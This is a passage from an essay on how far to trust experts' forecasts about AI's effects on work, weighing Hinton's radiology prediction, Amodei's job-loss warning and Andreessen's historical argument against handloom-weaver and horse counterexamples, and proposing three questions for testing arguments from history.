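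Some historians who know a lot about technology, meanwhile, get very little attention. Colleen Dunlavy, a historian of business and technology, asked at a symposium at MIT why her colleagues were so rarely heard in discussions of generative AI and the historical profession. Dunlavy (2024) notes in *A View from the Periphery, Thoughts on AI, and a Glance Backward* that only one of the seven contributors to an *American Historical Review* forum on AI was a historian. He was also the only historian on a four-person panel that Britain's Royal Historical Society then planned, to discuss whether the history of earlier technologies could help.

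Dunlavy wonders whether this was an accident of who knew whom and who had funding, or a sign of weakness in her field. Her count suggests that expertise on a subject doesn't guarantee an invitation to discuss it. It doesn't show that forecasters ignore historians, because she was talking about historical research and teaching. One of her suggestions, perhaps not entirely serious, is to ask today's AI magnates for money on the scale of Andrew Carnegie's grants, which had supported 204 scholars of American economic history by 1908. That would get historians heard, but it would also give them a reason not to criticize their funders.

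An expert's technical standing can lead people to trust their forecasts on social questions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Few people knew more about image recognition, but Hinton had no special knowledge of how hospitals divide up the work of radiologists, who besides reading scans also advise colleagues, choose which scans to take and answer for mistakes. By 2025 AI could read many scans well, but American hospitals were struggling to hire enough radiologists. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

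People also listen to the head of a company for other reasons. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He had probably seen models that the public hadn't, which gave him evidence about what they can do. He had no such advantage in predicting how employers, courts and voters would react. His interests don't help us judge the warning, because it both advertises Anthropic's product and invites governments to regulate it. Fisher and Severini would like a wider range of experts in these debates, which should help as long as people don't listen to the newcomers just as uncritically.

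### When to defer

Every reader has to defer to others on some claims. If it takes 20 hours to check a claim properly, checking one claim in each of a hundred articles would take a reader about a year of full-time work, and she would still have to trust the books she used.

Some good judgement is also impossible to write down, as Berlin argued about historians and statesmen. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say how she knows, and if a hospital ignored her until she could explain it, patients would die. But the hospital often finds out within hours whether she was right. Graefe, in *Predicting elections*, says we can expect useful forecasts from experts who know the situation well and get good feedback on their accuracy. Forecasters of transformative technology get very little feedback. Some of them may have judgement like the nurse's, but neither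 they nor their listeners can easily tell it from a hunch.

How far to trust an expert also depends on what the expert is talking about. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. A reader could therefore trust Devereaux on what happened in Athens and take seriously his warning about how a republic can fail, but look elsewhere for the probability of that happening. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders can justifiably form their own opinions more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a refined sense of whom to defer to and how.

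### Three questions for a learned argument

A listener who can't check a forecast can still ask three things about an argument from history:

1. Does the historical fact change the probability? The fact supports the forecast only if it is likelier when the forecast is true than when it is false.
2. Would the speaker have cited the opposite case as readily?
3. Does the speaker have a scored record on similar questions?

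The investor Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers, used history in this way in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He pointed out that people have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom and claimed that every major new technology has led to more jobs at higher wages. He concluded that AI won't cause mass unemployment.

The history of looms and computers is some evidence that people will find work alongside an AI that can do some of their tasks. It is much less informative about an AI that does nearly every job better and more cheaply, because no earlier machine could. One theory is that people always find new work, and another is that they find it only while machines leave them something to do. Both theories predict the history so far, so anyone who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so. Andreessen argues that such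 an AI would make prices collapse and that people's extra spending would create new jobs, but this is an economic argument that the history of looms does not strengthen.

Andreessen could have cited cases that point the other way. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 10,000 in 1860, and many of those who stayed in the trade became very poor. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Neither case refutes Andreessen, since total employment in Britain grew, and horses, unlike workers, can't retrain. But anyone who had looked for precedents before reaching a conclusion would have had to deal with both.

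Andreessen has done very well as an investor, but that isn't a scored record of forecasting employment. A venture investor can lose money on most of his companies and get rich from one, so he can succeed without being well calibrated. His firm also invests in AI companies. He may still be right, but his standing shouldn't change anyone's estimate of future unemployment. A pessimist who cited only the example of horses would give no better reason to change it.
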